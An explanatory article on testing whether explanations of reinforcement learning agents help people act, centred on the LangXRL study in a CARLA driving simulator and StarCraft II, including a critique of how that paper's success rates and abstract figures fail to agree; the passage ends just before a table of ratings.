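# Testing whether explanations of reinforcement learning agents help people act, in driving and StarCraft II

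## What it means for an explanation to help someone act

An actionability test measures whether people make better decisions after receiving an explanation of an AI agent's behaviour. Researchers run such tests in explainable reinforcement learning (XRL), which tries to make agents that learn by trial and reward understandable to people. The technical literature on XRL is large, and *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) reviewed more than 250 papers. There is less evidence about the people who receive the explanations. In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) complain that XRL researchers routinely evaluate explanations without consulting anyone, and that those who do consult people mostly ask for their opinions. *Decisions that Explain Themselves* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2022) did not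 rely on opinions alone. In that study, 14 people saw explanations of trained agents, then drove a simulated car and controlled a unit in the strategy game StarCraft II alongside such agents.

### An agent that has learned to drive

A simulated car approaches a crossing where a pedestrian is about to step off the kerb. The car's controller is a reinforcement learning (RL) agent, a program that has learned by trial and reward which action to take in each situation. At every time step, the agent receives a description of the situation, called the state, which includes the car's speed, the colour of the light, and the pedestrian's position and direction. It then selects an action, such as braking. The simulator returns a new state and a number, the reward, based on rules the designers set. If they want a car that arrives quickly and hits nobody, they might subtract one point for every second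 on the road and a thousand for a crash. The agent learns to maximise its expected total reward over time, so braking can be the better choice even though it loses a few points now.

Training produces the agent's policy, a rule that gives the probability π(a | s) of each action a in each state s. At the crossing, the policy might give 0.90 to braking, 0.08 to holding speed and 0.02 to swerving. A deterministic policy gives all the probability to a single action in each state. An episode is one complete run of the task, here a drive from the starting point to the destination or to a crash, and it can contain hundreds of actions.

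Those probabilities contain no reason for braking. In deep RL the policy is a neural network, which computes the 0.90 from a great many learned numbers, none of them labelled "pedestrian". Admoni, Hallak and colleagues attribute the difficulty of finding a reason to both these internal representations and the complicated reward structures that policies are learned from. Wu and colleagues add that an RL agent's decision can depend on what it observed earlier in the episode and also alters what it will observe next. The cause of a sudden stop may therefore lie several seconds back.

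A driver cannot always tell whether to brake by watching what an automated car does. A practitioner whom Wu and colleagues interviewed described a car that keeps its speed while a pedestrian crosses. The policy may have taken her into account, and the two paths cannot meet, or she may have no influence on its output. The two cases look identical from the driver's seat, but the driver needs to brake only in the second.

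Developers and end users need different things from an explanation of a self-driving car. An end user is a person who uses or works alongside the agent but did not build it. She cannot change the policy, but she can take the wheel, so she needs to know when to do so. A developer can change the agent itself. One of the 10 practitioners in Wu and colleagues' interviews had a car that kept colliding with others in roundabouts. The explanations suggested that the policy treated a roundabout as an intersection with missing traffic lights, so the team built a separate module for roundabouts. A passenger could do little with that diagnosis except be careful at roundabouts.

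The form of the explanation depends on who will use it. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) matches developers with analyses of individual data points and methods for modifying behaviour, and end users with a high-level rationale in human terms. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a shortcoming of current methods, which is that many highlight the features or states that mattered to a decision, and non-experts can struggle to interpret this output.

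### What counts as acting on an explanation

Gyevnar and Towers define actionability as "the ability of explanations to affect or change human behaviour". This definition suits a driving test, but it doesn't specify whether the change must be for the better. For example, a driver might read that the car brakes for pedestrians, conclude that it brakes for anything on the road, and stop watching for cyclists. The explanation would count as actionable because it changed her behaviour, even though the change was for the worse. Gyevnar and Towers warn that users with strong incorrect beliefs about an agent can go further astray than users who had no explanation. To show that an explanation improves people's actions, a test therefore also needs a standard of success, such as the share of drives that end at the destination without a collision.

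Orgad and colleagues use the word for interpretability research in general, including research that leads engineers to modify a model. They too treat improvement as the ideal outcome without making it part of the definition, but they require that the insight lead to decisions people would not otherwise have made. This condition is demanding because a researcher has to observe people without the explanation to know what they would otherwise have done.

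In work on algorithmic recourse, "actionable" has a narrower meaning. Recourse is what a person can do about an automated decision that went against her, such as a refused loan. In *An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI*, Singh, Miller and colleagues (2024) call an explanation actionable if people can use it to identify actions that would change the decision. With their tool, the recipient rates seven statements, including that the information is clear, that it gives the reasons for the decision, that it points to at least one feasible action, and that it lets her break an action into steps. They tried the tool with 165 online workers, who read invented cases about loans and about employees likely to resign. In one study, participants chose the more actionable of two explanations, and in a parallel study, other participants rated explanations with the tool.

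Explanations that recommended specific actions did better than those that described how the facts would have to differ, which in turn did better than typical examples from the data. The tool reproduced part of that order. Only two of its seven statements distinguished recommendations from descriptions of different facts in the loan cases, and only one of those two, about explicit steps, did so in the employment cases. Singh and colleagues call what they measured *perceived* actionability, since nobody in the study had a real loan to win back. The tool is a poor fit for the driver at the crossing, who has no verdict to overturn and has to decide what to do in the next two seconds.

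Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026), in *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, instead define the term more broadly. They interviewed nine doctors and five teachers about imagined AI systems that recommended drug doses or placed students in computer science courses, and asked what each person would do with the information on a mock screen. From the answers, they catalogued 12 categories of information and 60 actions. Some actions take place within the system (opening a patient's record), some outside it (ringing the pharmacist), and some in the user's head. Those in the user's head were by far the most common, with 2,190 instances against 200 and 270 for the other two groups. One doctor, asked what she would do after learning which variables the model used, said she would trust it more, and conceded that this was "not an active verb".

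Mansi and colleagues have a reasonable case for counting such changes, because a doctor who has stopped trusting a system will treat the next patient differently. But the wide definition creates a difficulty for experiments, because if coming to trust the car counts as an action, an explanation that produces misplaced trust has succeeded. The data would include no crash or safe arrival to show whether the trust was misplaced. In the interviews, people also looked at a screen that did not respond and said what they expected to do. Their answers are a good source of hypotheses about which decisions an explanation might affect, but a test would have to observe those decisions.

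### Ratings, predictions and acts

Suppose a participant watches a self-driving car brake at a crossing and reads that it braked to avoid a pedestrian. Researchers can test whether the explanation helped her in three ways. They can ask her to rate it, for example by scoring how well she now understands the car from 1 to 7. They can give her a prediction test, in which they show her a new scene with the pedestrian standing still at the kerb, ask what the car will do, and compare her answer with what the policy actually does. Or they can give her an acting test, in which they put her in control of a car in the same traffic and count how many drives she completes safely.

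Ratings are easy to collect, and they matter for adoption because people may well refuse a tool they dislike. But they record opinions about the explanation, and Gyevnar and Towers point out that they depend on who answers and how the question is worded. A rating can also sound like evidence that someone can predict what the agent will do. In *CausalXRL* (2026), a study of explanations for a strategy game, one expert reported feeling "more confident in predicting the agent's next moves" because of directed links between causes. Testing that ability would have meant asking the expert to predict the moves and checking the answers.

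In *ReShap* (2026), fifty people looked at situations from the video game Ms. Pac-Man together with a decision tree, a branching set of if–then rules that controlled the player's character. They worked out which action the tree would select, and the researchers recorded their accuracy, their response time and their trust in the model, rated from 1 to 5. Because participants could see the tree, their accuracy shows whether they could follow its rules. Researchers would need another test to show whether participants could predict the character's actions without the tree.

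Researchers can also ask people to predict things other than the agent's next action. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025), people had to identify the agent's goal, and the best of several explanation methods led them to the right one 53.0% of the time. Researchers can also ask what would have to change in the scene for the agent to act differently, such as whether the car would still brake if the pedestrian were walking away. All these questions have definite answers, provided the researchers can establish the agent's goal or run the policy on the altered scene. But the explanation can't include the answer, which rules out "the car will now brake" when people are predicting the next action, although that might be just what a driver needs. Participants can also guess, which is easy when the agent brakes in most of the scenes.

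An acting test comes closest to the purpose of explaining an agent to an end user, but Gyevnar and Towers note in their table of measures that people can complete the task without any explanation. A competent driver will reach most destinations with or without one. Her score also depends on her reflexes, her caution and her familiarity with the keyboard, as well as on the explanation. She might rate the explanation highly, wrongly predict what the car will do at the next crossing, and still drive safely because she slows down for everybody.

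### Explanations before the task and explanations during it

An acting test measures different things depending on when participants see the explanations. In the driving and StarCraft II tests, participants first watched agents and read explanations in an exposure phase, then took the controls. Drivers had to remember what they had learned and apply it to streets they had not seen, so a better score is some evidence that they learned something general about how the agents behave.

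People can also receive explanations while they are acting. Gyevnar and Towers give an example from a small invented game in which a human plays a villager and an agent plays a soldier. When a message says that the soldier is about to cross a bridge because a skeleton is approaching from the south, the human moves closer to the soldier. On the road, the car ahead might display "braking for the pedestrian on the left." The driver behind can react without having learned anything about the car's policy, so she may be no better on her next drive if the display is off. A live explanation also competes with the road for her attention. A good result with one kind of timing is therefore weak evidence about the other.

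### The parts of an acting test

Any test of whether an explanation helps someone act has five parts: an explanation, a task, a score, a comparison and a sample. The chess study in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) is a clear example because its task is so small. Participants practised on puzzles with advice from a chess program, then solved more puzzles for a bonus.

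| Part | What researchers have to settle | The chess study by Shymanski and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | What people see, and when | A sentence about the recommended move, during practice only: "This forks the king and rook with your pawn" |
| Task | What people do afterwards | Up to five test puzzles, each with one correct sequence of two moves |
| Score | What counts as doing well | Fewer moves and less time |
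| Comparison | What other people get instead | The recommended move alone, or the move with an empty sentence: "This move is the most advantageous" |
| Sample | Who takes part, and how many | Paid online workers in the United States who knew the basic rules of chess |

The score deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. Shymanski and colleagues computed it for each attempt as the inverse of the geometric mean of moves and seconds, which is 1/√(m × t) for m moves in t seconds. A participant who makes the two correct moves in 72 seconds gets 1/√144, or about 0.083. Another who tries four moves in 18 seconds gets 1/√72, or about 0.118, which is higher than the score of the participant who made no mistakes. Whether that ranking is right depends on what the explanation was for. Driving studies face the same choice, since a score for safe arrivals rewards a very slow driver and a score for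 speed penalises her.

How much acting differs from predicting also depends on the task. In the chess study they were nearly the same, because participants had to find the move that the program would rate best, so anyone who could predict the program could solve the puzzle. A participant driving among RL agents, however, has to anticipate the other cars and then choose a sensible action of her own, which may be very different from what an agent would do in her place.

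The composition of the sample matters as well as its size. Explaining what a fork is in chess can help a beginner a good deal but does nothing for a club player, so the same explanation could have a large effect in one group and none in another. Shymanski and colleagues asked participants to describe themselves as beginners, intermediates or experts and found no evidence that the answers were related to performance, which suggests that self-reports are not a reliable measure of skill.

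## How the explanations under test were produced

LangXRL, which Wu and colleagues built and tested, writes a sentence explaining each decision an agent makes. It looks for the reason by hiding objects from the agent and measuring how much the agent's action probabilities change. The study compared LangXRL with rationalization, a method that learns to explain an agent's actions from what people say while doing the task themselves. Both methods produce plain English, so a driver who reads that the car braked for a pedestrian cannot tell from the wording whether the pedestrian affected the agent's decision.

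### Complaints about earlier tools

Wu and colleagues designed LangXRL after half-hour video interviews with 10 people who regularly used explanation tools on RL agents. The interviewees worked on recommender systems, game AI, wind farms, autonomous driving and RL research. They wanted explanations to catch bad decisions, find the limits of an algorithm, and help end users judge when to trust an agent. Wu and colleagues sorted their complaints into four groups and traced each group to a way of building explanations.

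Some tools train a simple model, such as a decision tree, to imitate the policy and then show it to users. One practitioner's tool of this kind kept producing statements like "Unit A attacks because it sees Unit B" and was plainly wrong about more sophisticated moves. Wu and colleagues call this fault *simplism*. They use *parochialism* for explanations that fail in new situations, usually because the tool had too little data or relied on unrealistic assumptions about the task. For example, one interviewee's tool worked on the first level of the video game Montezuma's Revenge but not in every game.

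*Formalism* means giving explanations that are too abstract for the people who need them. A practitioner who used saliency maps, which highlight the influential parts of an image, had to explain the maps to end users every time. Even users who understood them could not see how the highlighted parts led to the decision. The last fault, *subjectivism*, means crediting the agent with reasoning it does not do. A developer of self-driving cars had a tool whose explanation was that the car sped up because the next light was about to turn green and might not stay green for long. The developer doubted that the policy could work this out and suspected that the car sped up because the road went downhill.

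All 10 interviewees were practitioners, so Wu and colleagues heard about end users' difficulties second-hand. Based on the interviews, they set four requirements for LangXRL: it should reflect the policy's actual reasoning, use plain language, work in any situation and with most RL algorithms, and let users choose what to examine.

### Masking an object

LangXRL builds on older perturbation methods, which *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) describes as altering part of a model's input and measuring how the output changes. Earlier work on RL agents blurred parts of the image, but LangXRL removes whole objects, whose names can be used in a sentence.

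An image-recognition network called Mask R-CNN finds the objects in the agent's current observation and marks each one's pixels. LangXRL sets one object's pixels to zero, which leaves a black shape where the object was. It then runs the policy again on the altered image, with the earlier observations unchanged, and compares the new action probabilities with the original ones.

The comparison uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If P holds the original probabilities, Q the new ones, and M = (P + Q)/2 their average, then

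D(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(a) ln[P(a)/M(a)] + ½ Σ Q(a) ln[Q(a)/M(a)],

where each sum runs over all the actions a. The result is 0 if the two distributions are identical and ln 2, about 0.693, if they have no action in common. The unit is the nat, because the formula uses natural logarithms.

For example, a car approaching a crossing might have a probability of 0.9 of braking and 0.1 of continuing. When LangXRL masks the pedestrian, the probabilities become 0.2 and 0.8. The average of the two distributions is 0.55 and 0.45. Their Kullback-Leibler divergences from that average are about 0.293 and 0.258 nats, and the mean of these is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, about 0.275 nats. LangXRL then restores the pedestrian and masks a parked car instead. The probabilities become 0.88 and 0.12, and the divergence is only about 0.0005 nats. By this measure, the pedestrian influenced the decision far more than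 the parked car did.

The measure is cruder for a deterministic policy, because masking an object scores ln 2 if the action changes and 0 if it doesn't. LangXRL therefore can't rank objects that contribute to the decision but don't change the action when masked alone.

### From influences to a sentence

Wu and colleagues reject masking each object in all the earlier observations too as a way to find causes from earlier in the episode, because it misses influence that passes through other objects and because the computation grows with the square of the episode's length. For 10 objects and 200 time steps, it would take on the order of 400,000 operations, compared with on the order of 2,000 for LangXRL's alternative.

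The alternative is an influence graph, in which each layer stands for a time step and each node stands for an object present at that step. LangXRL calculates how much the objects in one layer influence those in the next and draws an edge wherever the influence exceeds a threshold. The edge's weight is the size of the influence.

In the crossing example, suppose the threshold is 0.05. The parked car gets no edge to the braking decision, and the pedestrian gets one with a weight of 0.275. Suppose also that a van in front slowed down for her, and that the car responded partly to the van. There are then two routes from the pedestrian at step 1 to the car's decision at step 3:

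| Route | First edge | Second edge | Most that can flow | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian at step 1 → pedestrian at step 2 → car's decision | 0.30 | 0.275 | 0.275 | 0.575 |
| Pedestrian at step 1 → van at step 2 → car's decision | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.32 |

LangXRL scores the pedestrian's influence at step 1 by calculating the maximum flow to the decision. It treats the edges as pipes and their weights as capacities, so each route carries only as much as its narrowest pipe allows. Here the maximum flow is 0.275 + 0.12 = 0.395. This score is useful for ranking earlier events, but it doesn't measure the effect of removing the pedestrian from the whole episode, because LangXRL never runs that experiment.

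To write the explanation, LangXRL takes the object with the most influence on the decision and finds the path with the greatest total weight from that object to the agent. In the example, this path follows the pedestrian herself. Her horizontal coordinate increases along it, so she is moving right. To find the object that the decision affected most, LangXRL masks the agent and observes how the other objects' behaviour changes. It then puts the results into the template "I observed ..., so I ... to ...". If the pedestrian is also the object most affected, the sentence reads, "I observed a pedestrian moving right, so I brake to avoid the pedestrian."

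The first half of that sentence has more support than the second. Masking showed that the pedestrian's presence raised the probability of braking. The word "to" implies a purpose, but the graph contains only the car's effect on another object. Coordinates can show that the pedestrian reached the other side, but it is an interpretation to say the car was trying to achieve this. The formula also needs action probabilities for whatever is being influenced. RL agents supply them, but simulated pedestrians and StarCraft II's enemy units, which the game's built-in AI controls, are not RL agents. Wu and colleagues give no separate formula for them.

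### The interface

LangXRL displays the sentence below a replay of the episode. The explanation updates when a user chooses a time step with a slider or clicks on an agent. Small sketches of the preceding steps appear alongside, with darker backgrounds and thicker connecting lines for the steps that had more influence. Clicking on a sketch opens a list of what the agent observed at that step, with the important items in bold. A user short of time can press play and see explanations of only the important decisions.

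The user can also edit the items on the list, and LangXRL recalculates what the agent would do. At the crossing, she could move the pedestrian back onto the pavement and see whether the car still braked. This lets her test an explanation herself, but Wu and colleagues found that some participants did not know how to use the editing function effectively. In long episodes, they often did not know which of the many values to change first. Wu and colleagues suggest showing a few influential values by default and recording each edit as a branch of a tree, so that users can keep track of what they have tried.

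The rival method had no interface of this kind, so participants who used LangXRL received more than a different sentence.

### Explanations learned from people

The rationalization method learns from explanations given by human players. In *Rationalization*, Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) asked 12 people to think aloud while playing Frogger, a game about crossing a road full of obstacles. The players then matched their remarks to their moves, which produced 225 pairs of actions and explanations. The researchers used these pairs to write a grammar, a set of rules that generates a suitable sentence for any situation and move. They then used its sentences to train a neural network of a type common in machine translation. The network translates a move and the situations before and after it into a sentence.

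On three test maps, the network's sentence matched the correct grammar rule 69% to 80% of the time, compared with 17% to 20% for always choosing the most common rule. But the correct rule is the one that fits what human players said, so even a perfect score would show only that the network explains moves as those players did.

The agent's policy isn't one of the network's inputs. Suppose two cars brake at the same crossing, one because of the pedestrian and the other because its policy slows down at every traffic light. The scene, action and result are the same, so the network produces the same sentence for both. If the people who supplied the training examples usually mentioned pedestrians, the network will wrongly say that the second car braked because of the pedestrian. Wu and colleagues blame this kind of training for the story about the light that was about to turn green.

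A follow-up, *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019), varied the network's inputs to produce different styles of explanation. In one configuration, the network received the same view of the game that the agent needs in order to learn to play. This doesn't solve the problem, because two policies can receive the same input and respond to different parts of it.

Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge that a rationalization need not reflect the true decision process, although it should give some insight into what the agent is doing. They argue that people often explain their own behaviour in this way, and that a quick, familiar explanation may suit someone who is working with an agent in real time. Their evaluation measured satisfaction and did not require participants to predict a robot's actions or work with one. Fifty-three people watched videos of three robots that behaved identically. One robot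 rationalized its moves, one announced them, and one displayed numerical values. Participants ranked the rationalizing robot highest, and one participant felt able to "get into" its mind.

### Whether LangXRL's explanations are faithful

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation *faithful* if it accurately reflects how a model reached its output, and *plausible* if people find it convincing. They point out that a text generator trained on human explanations may not produce faithful ones. There is more reason to expect faithful explanations from LangXRL, because it runs the policy itself. If the policy ignores the pedestrian, masking her should barely change the action probabilities, and LangXRL should fill the template with another object.

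User studies can't confirm that claim. Wu and colleagues asked participants to rate how consistent the explanations were with the agents' behaviour, but Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgements of explanations measure plausibility, since people who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. Better performance on a task doesn't confirm the claim either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when a model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users perform better because they trust the model when the highlighting looks sensible, even though the highlighting is unrelated to the model's reasoning. An acting test can therefore show that LangXRL's sentences are useful without showing that they are true, and the case for their truth has to rest on the method.

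The black shape left by masking is a weakness because a driving policy trained on images of roads with and without pedestrians is unlikely to have seen a road with a pedestrian-shaped hole in it. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) explain in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that if a language model was never trained on a blank symbol, its response to one depends largely on its design and its random starting weights, because no data has taught it how to respond. Masking a word does change the model's output, but the change may not show what the model learned about that word, even though people interpret it that way.

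In the crossing example, this could distort the score in either direction. The policy might treat the black shape as an obstacle and keep the probability of braking at 0.85. The pedestrian's influence would then be about 0.003 nats instead of 0.275, and she would drop out of the graph. A strange image could also change the policy's output for reasons unrelated to pedestrians, making an irrelevant object look important.

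Hase and colleagues propose training models on masked inputs as well as normal ones. In their experiments with text classifiers, this lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets. For LangXRL, it would mean retraining the policy before explaining it, and the retrained policy might make different decisions. In a driving simulator, a simpler check is to delete the pedestrian and redraw the scene with the road behind her. The problem may also be smaller in StarCraft II if the policy receives a list of the visible units instead of an image, since units regularly disappear from such a list when they die. Wu and colleagues describe masking only for images.

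An earlier paper, *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019), changed the scene to test claims that researchers had based on saliency maps, including the popular idea that agents in a brick-breaking game learn to aim at tunnels through the wall. When the researchers mirrored parts of the scene, the saliency pattern around the tunnel did not mirror with them, so the idea did not hold for all tunnels. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) warns that perturbation methods depend on the choice of parameters. One of LangXRL's parameters is the threshold for drawing an edge, and Wu and colleagues do not report its value.

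Another problem is that the template names only one cause. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this and note that two factors can have much the same effect on a decision. They suggest showing every path whose weight exceeds a threshold. That would help if a pedestrian and a red light each had a measurable influence, but it would fail if either alone was enough to make the car brake. Suppose two pedestrians cross side by side. If one is masked, the car still brakes for the other, and the probability of braking might fall only from 0.9 to 0.88. Each pedestrian then scores about 0.0005, the same as the parked car, and neither gets an edge. LangXRL might then name a distant traffic light that has a small influence of its own. Masking both pedestrians together would reveal the cause, but with 10 objects there are already 45 pairs to try.

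This kind of error is serious for a driver, who could conclude that the car ignores pedestrians in groups, or that it brakes at that light whether or not anyone is crossing.

### Later work on explaining policies in language

Large language models have since made fluent explanations much easier to produce. In *Translate Policy to Language*, a paper for the ICLR machine learning conference, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) train one to explain decisions it has not been shown. The paper shares an author with the LangXRL study. In the StarCraft II experiment, the model reads four consecutive steps of a unit's record, including positions, health and earlier moves but not the final move, and writes an analysis of the situation. Training rewards analyses from which other language models can infer the missing move. Their judgements are noisy, so another network learns to turn them into a more reliable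 reward.

Yang and colleagues scored the StarCraft II explanations by asking another language model, GPT-4o, to infer the move from them. It succeeded 76.4% of the time, against 72.2% with the best competing method. Hiding any explicit mention of the move reduced the figure to 74.3%, so GPT-4o was not relying only on those mentions. Yang and colleagues claim that the explanations are faithful in a behavioural sense, because they reproduce the agent's outputs from its inputs. But an explanation can lead to the right action for the wrong reason. In the example of the two braking cars, explanations that mentioned the pedestrian in both cases would earn just as high a reward.

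The study also included 45 human participants, but the results it reports from them concern mathematics problems, and none of them controlled a StarCraft II unit. In a prediction test, they read explanations and chose the answer that each one seemed to lead to. They were right 89.2% of the time with the new method and 63.5% with the next best. They were then polled on which explanation was the most "actionable", meaning the one that made it clearest which answer to select, and the new method received 46% of the votes.

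Other recent projects also did not test whether explanations help people act. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) built *TalkToAgent*, which uses five language-model agents to match a user's question to a suitable explanation tool. They evaluated it on an agent controlling liquid in four connected tanks, measuring how often the system chose the right tool and assessing the explanations qualitatively. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2026) extracts rules from the explanations and checks whether they are correct, which addresses faithfulness more directly than a satisfaction survey does. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), people rated the explanations and answered questions about how several agents coordinated their tasks.

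*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026), a study of automated planning, came closer to testing whether explanations help people act. It randomly assigned 131 online participants to one of two versions of an explanation system and paid each a bonus of up to £5 based on the value of the best plan they achieved. Participants had to use what they learned, but they worked with a planner rather than an RL agent.

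## The driving and StarCraft II tests and their results

Wu and colleagues tested whether LangXRL's explanations help people act by having participants take an agent's place in city traffic and in a StarCraft II squad. Participants did better after using LangXRL than after using the rationalization method, completing 90.3% of drives compared with 68.4% and winning 65.2% of battles compared with 51.5%. The abstract gives different figures for the improvement, and several details of the procedure are missing.

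### The participants and the session

Seven of the 14 participants developed RL models: four engineers, two graduate students and a professor. The other seven were end users of those models. Participants were 21 to 47 years old, and each received a $15 gift card for a session of about an hour.

Participants first read a tutorial and installed LangXRL on their own computers with the researchers' help. In the exposure phase, they viewed LangXRL's explanations through its interface and read the rationalization method's plain-text explanation of each action. At the end of the session, they answered questions on 7-point scales and gave a ten-minute interview.

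During the exposure phase, developers watched agents in which Wu and colleagues had planted faults and had to find those faults, while end users watched agents without planted faults. All 14 people then took the same acting test. Wu and colleagues reasoned that participants would succeed more often if they knew the agents' odd behaviour and limitations, or trusted the agents to the right degree.

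### Driving in CARLA

The driving test took place in CARLA, an open-source city traffic simulator used to train and test self-driving cars. Wu and colleagues put 150 cars and 30 pedestrians on one of its maps, Town10-HD. RL agents drove the cars and had been trained to reach a destination as soon as possible without a collision. Each participant took over one car with the keyboard while agents drove the other 149. Participants drove 10 episodes each, with a random starting point and destination every time, so remembering a route from the exposure phase was little help.

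The score was the share of episodes in which the participant reached the destination without a collision. Wu and colleagues mention no reward for speed, although they had trained the agents to hurry, and they don't say whether drives had a time limit. They also don't say how they counted crashes that another car caused. This could matter a lot with 149 agents on the road, because a participant might fail through no fault of her own, or might avoid a crash because she knew what mistakes the agents tended to make.

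Some participants did notice habits of this kind in the agent. One discovered that it always ignored a bicycle coming from the right and would hit it, and said he would be very careful when using the agent. Another noticed that the agent turned the wheel more suddenly for a pedestrian than for another vehicle, when gentle braking would usually have been enough. A driver who expects that swerve can leave more room in the next lane. A third learned that the agent would not brake below 3 miles per hour unless the light turned red, but learned it "from watching replay", which only LangXRL offered.

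### Three marines against three

In a full game of StarCraft II, players gather resources, construct buildings and raise armies. Micromanagement is the much smaller part in which a player moves individual units during a battle and chooses their targets. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) turned micromanagement into a standard set of problems for RL research. A separate agent controls each allied unit, and the game's built-in AI controls the enemy using scripted rules. Wu and colleagues chose a map called 3m, on which three marines, soldiers who shoot from a distance, fight three identical marines.

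On this map, a living marine has eight possible actions. It can move in one of four directions, stop, or attack one of the three enemies. It can see up to 9 units away but shoot only up to 6, so it has to move before it can fire. The allies win if they kill all three enemies within the time limit and lose if time runs out.

The main skill is *focus fire*, in which several units attack the same enemy. Suppose each marine fires once a second and dies after nine hits. If the three allies each shoot at a different enemy, no enemy dies until the ninth second. If all three shoot at the same one, it dies after three seconds, leaving only two enemy marines to fire back. The allies also need to avoid *overkill*, which means wasting shots on an enemy that is already about to die. A participant with plenty of experience in these battles was impressed that LangXRL's explanations mentioned focus fire.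 Such an explanation might help a beginner learn to shoot at the same enemy as the other two marines.

Participants controlled one marine with the keyboard, agents controlled the other two, and the score was the share of 10 battles that this human-agent team won. Wu and colleagues do not describe the keys or the speed of the game. In ordinary StarCraft II, an idle unit shoots back when an enemy attacks it, but Samvelyan and colleagues switched this off for allied units so that agents would have to learn tactics themselves. If Wu and colleagues kept this setting, a participant's marine did not shoot back while the participant hesitated over the keys, which could have made the task awkward for people.

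For trained agents, 3m is the easiest map in the set. Samvelyan and colleagues found that two standard learning algorithms solved it fully, meaning a median win rate above 95%, and they recommend the map for finding bugs in new code. In Wu and colleagues' study, human-agent teams won 65.2% of battles after their human members had used LangXRL. Wu and colleagues do not report how often their agents won without a human. If the agents were about as good as those of Samvelyan and colleagues, replacing one of them with a person lowered the team's win rate by about 30 percentage points after LangXRL and about 43 after the rationalization method. The better explanations would then have reduced the harm a person did to the team's results, but end users would have done best to leave the marine to the agent, which the test did not let them do.

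### Two versions of the improvement

In the abstract, Wu and colleagues claim that LangXRL helped end users improve their performance by 25.1% in driving and 16.9% in StarCraft II. The success rates in the text don't support either number. The success rate with LangXRL was higher than with the rationalization method by 21.9 percentage points in driving and 13.7 in StarCraft II, which are relative improvements of 32.0% and 26.6%.

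The abstract's figures do appear if one subtracts the rates in the other direction:

| | After LangXRL | After rationalization | Difference between methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives completed | 90.3% | 68.4% | 21.9 points |
| Battles won | 65.2% | 51.5% | 13.7 points |
| Difference between tasks | 25.1 points | 16.9 points | |

Both match to the decimal place, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. Someone writing the abstract may have subtracted one task's success rate from the other's instead of comparing the two explanation methods on the same task. The 25.1 would then show only that people who had used LangXRL succeeded more often at driving than at StarCraft II, which is not evidence about the explanations. Or the abstract may be right, and two rates may be swapped in the text. If participants completed 65.2% of drives after the rationalization method and won 68.4% of battles after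 LangXRL, the gains are 25.1 points in driving and 16.9 in StarCraft II.

LangXRL does better in both tasks on either reading, so the slip affects only the size of its advantage. Neither the abstract nor the text shows which reading is correct, nor does the preprint's history. Wu and colleagues posted the first version on 1 December 2022 and replaced it ten days later with a file of the same listed size, 2,731 kilobytes, without noting what had changed. The figures in the text are safer to quote because they are the success rates themselves, from which readers can calculate the differences.

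The abstract also describes these gains as gains for end users. But half of the 14 participants who took the test were developers, and Wu and colleagues don't report a separate score for end users. The two groups could have had very different results. In an extreme case, end users might have completed 80.6% of drives with either method, showing no benefit from the explanations, while developers went from 56.2% to 100%. The combined rates would still be 68.4% and 90.3%.

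The success rates also don't fit the expected number of episodes. If 14 people each drove 10 episodes after each method, every rate should be a whole number of successes divided by 140. But 126 successes make 90.0% and 127 make 90.7%, so no number of successes gives 90.3%. The other three rates don't fit 140 episodes either, and none of the four fits 70, the total if each person played half as many. Wu and colleagues may have left out some episodes, or some people may have played fewer than others, but the paper mentions neither.

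### Finding planted faults

The developers searched for faults in a separate test with its own score. Wu and colleagues chose 10 time steps in each task and overrode the agent's decision at each one. For example, a car might drive on when its policy would have stopped it. The seven developers then reported every decision that looked abnormal to them.

One participant explained how LangXRL made this easier in StarCraft II. Agents with low health tend to hide from the enemy, so if LangXRL highlighted a unit's low health as the important influence and the unit attacked anyway, something had gone wrong.

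In the driving test, the developers made 94 reports with LangXRL, of which 61 concerned planted faults. This was 87.1% of the possible 70 (10 faults for each of seven developers). With the rationalization method, they found 66.2%. The abstract gives the difference, 20.9 percentage points, for "abnormal behaviors and limitations", but the figure covers only faults in the driving task, since Wu and colleagues assessed limitations with a rating. They describe the StarCraft II results as similar but give no numbers in the text.

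The other 33 reports are in some ways more interesting, because an overridden decision comes from outside the policy, and finding one isn't the same as finding a flaw in what the agent has learned. Wu and colleagues asked other RL practitioners to judge these 33 decisions, and the practitioners classified 27 as abnormal, so the developers had apparently found oddities in the agents' driving that nobody had planted. The paper doesn't report how many they found with the rationalization method, which would be useful to know.

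Some of the arithmetic is again hard to follow. Wu and colleagues define the false alarm rate as the percentage of reported decisions that were not abnormal, which would be 6 out of 94, or 6.4%. But they report 18.2%, which is 6 out of the 33 decisions they had not tampered with. For the rationalization method, they report 30.7% and give no counts. The 66.2% is also impossible with 70 planted faults, because 46 out of 70 is 65.7% and 47 out of 70 is 67.1%.

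Wu and colleagues then changed the decisions the developers had reported and ran the driving agents again. The changes based on LangXRL raised the agents' success rate from 20.6% to 62.3%. Those based on the rationalization method raised it less, "by 25.7%", which could mean to 46.3% or, if the figure is relative, to 25.9%.

If the developers searched for the same 10 faults with both methods, they had an advantage the second time because they could remember some of the faults. Wu and colleagues do not say whether the faults were the same or which method came first.

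### What participants thought of the explanations

Ratings also mostly favoured LangXRL. The table gives medians on the 7-point scale, with the range of the middle half of the answers in brackets where Wu and colleagues report it for both methods.

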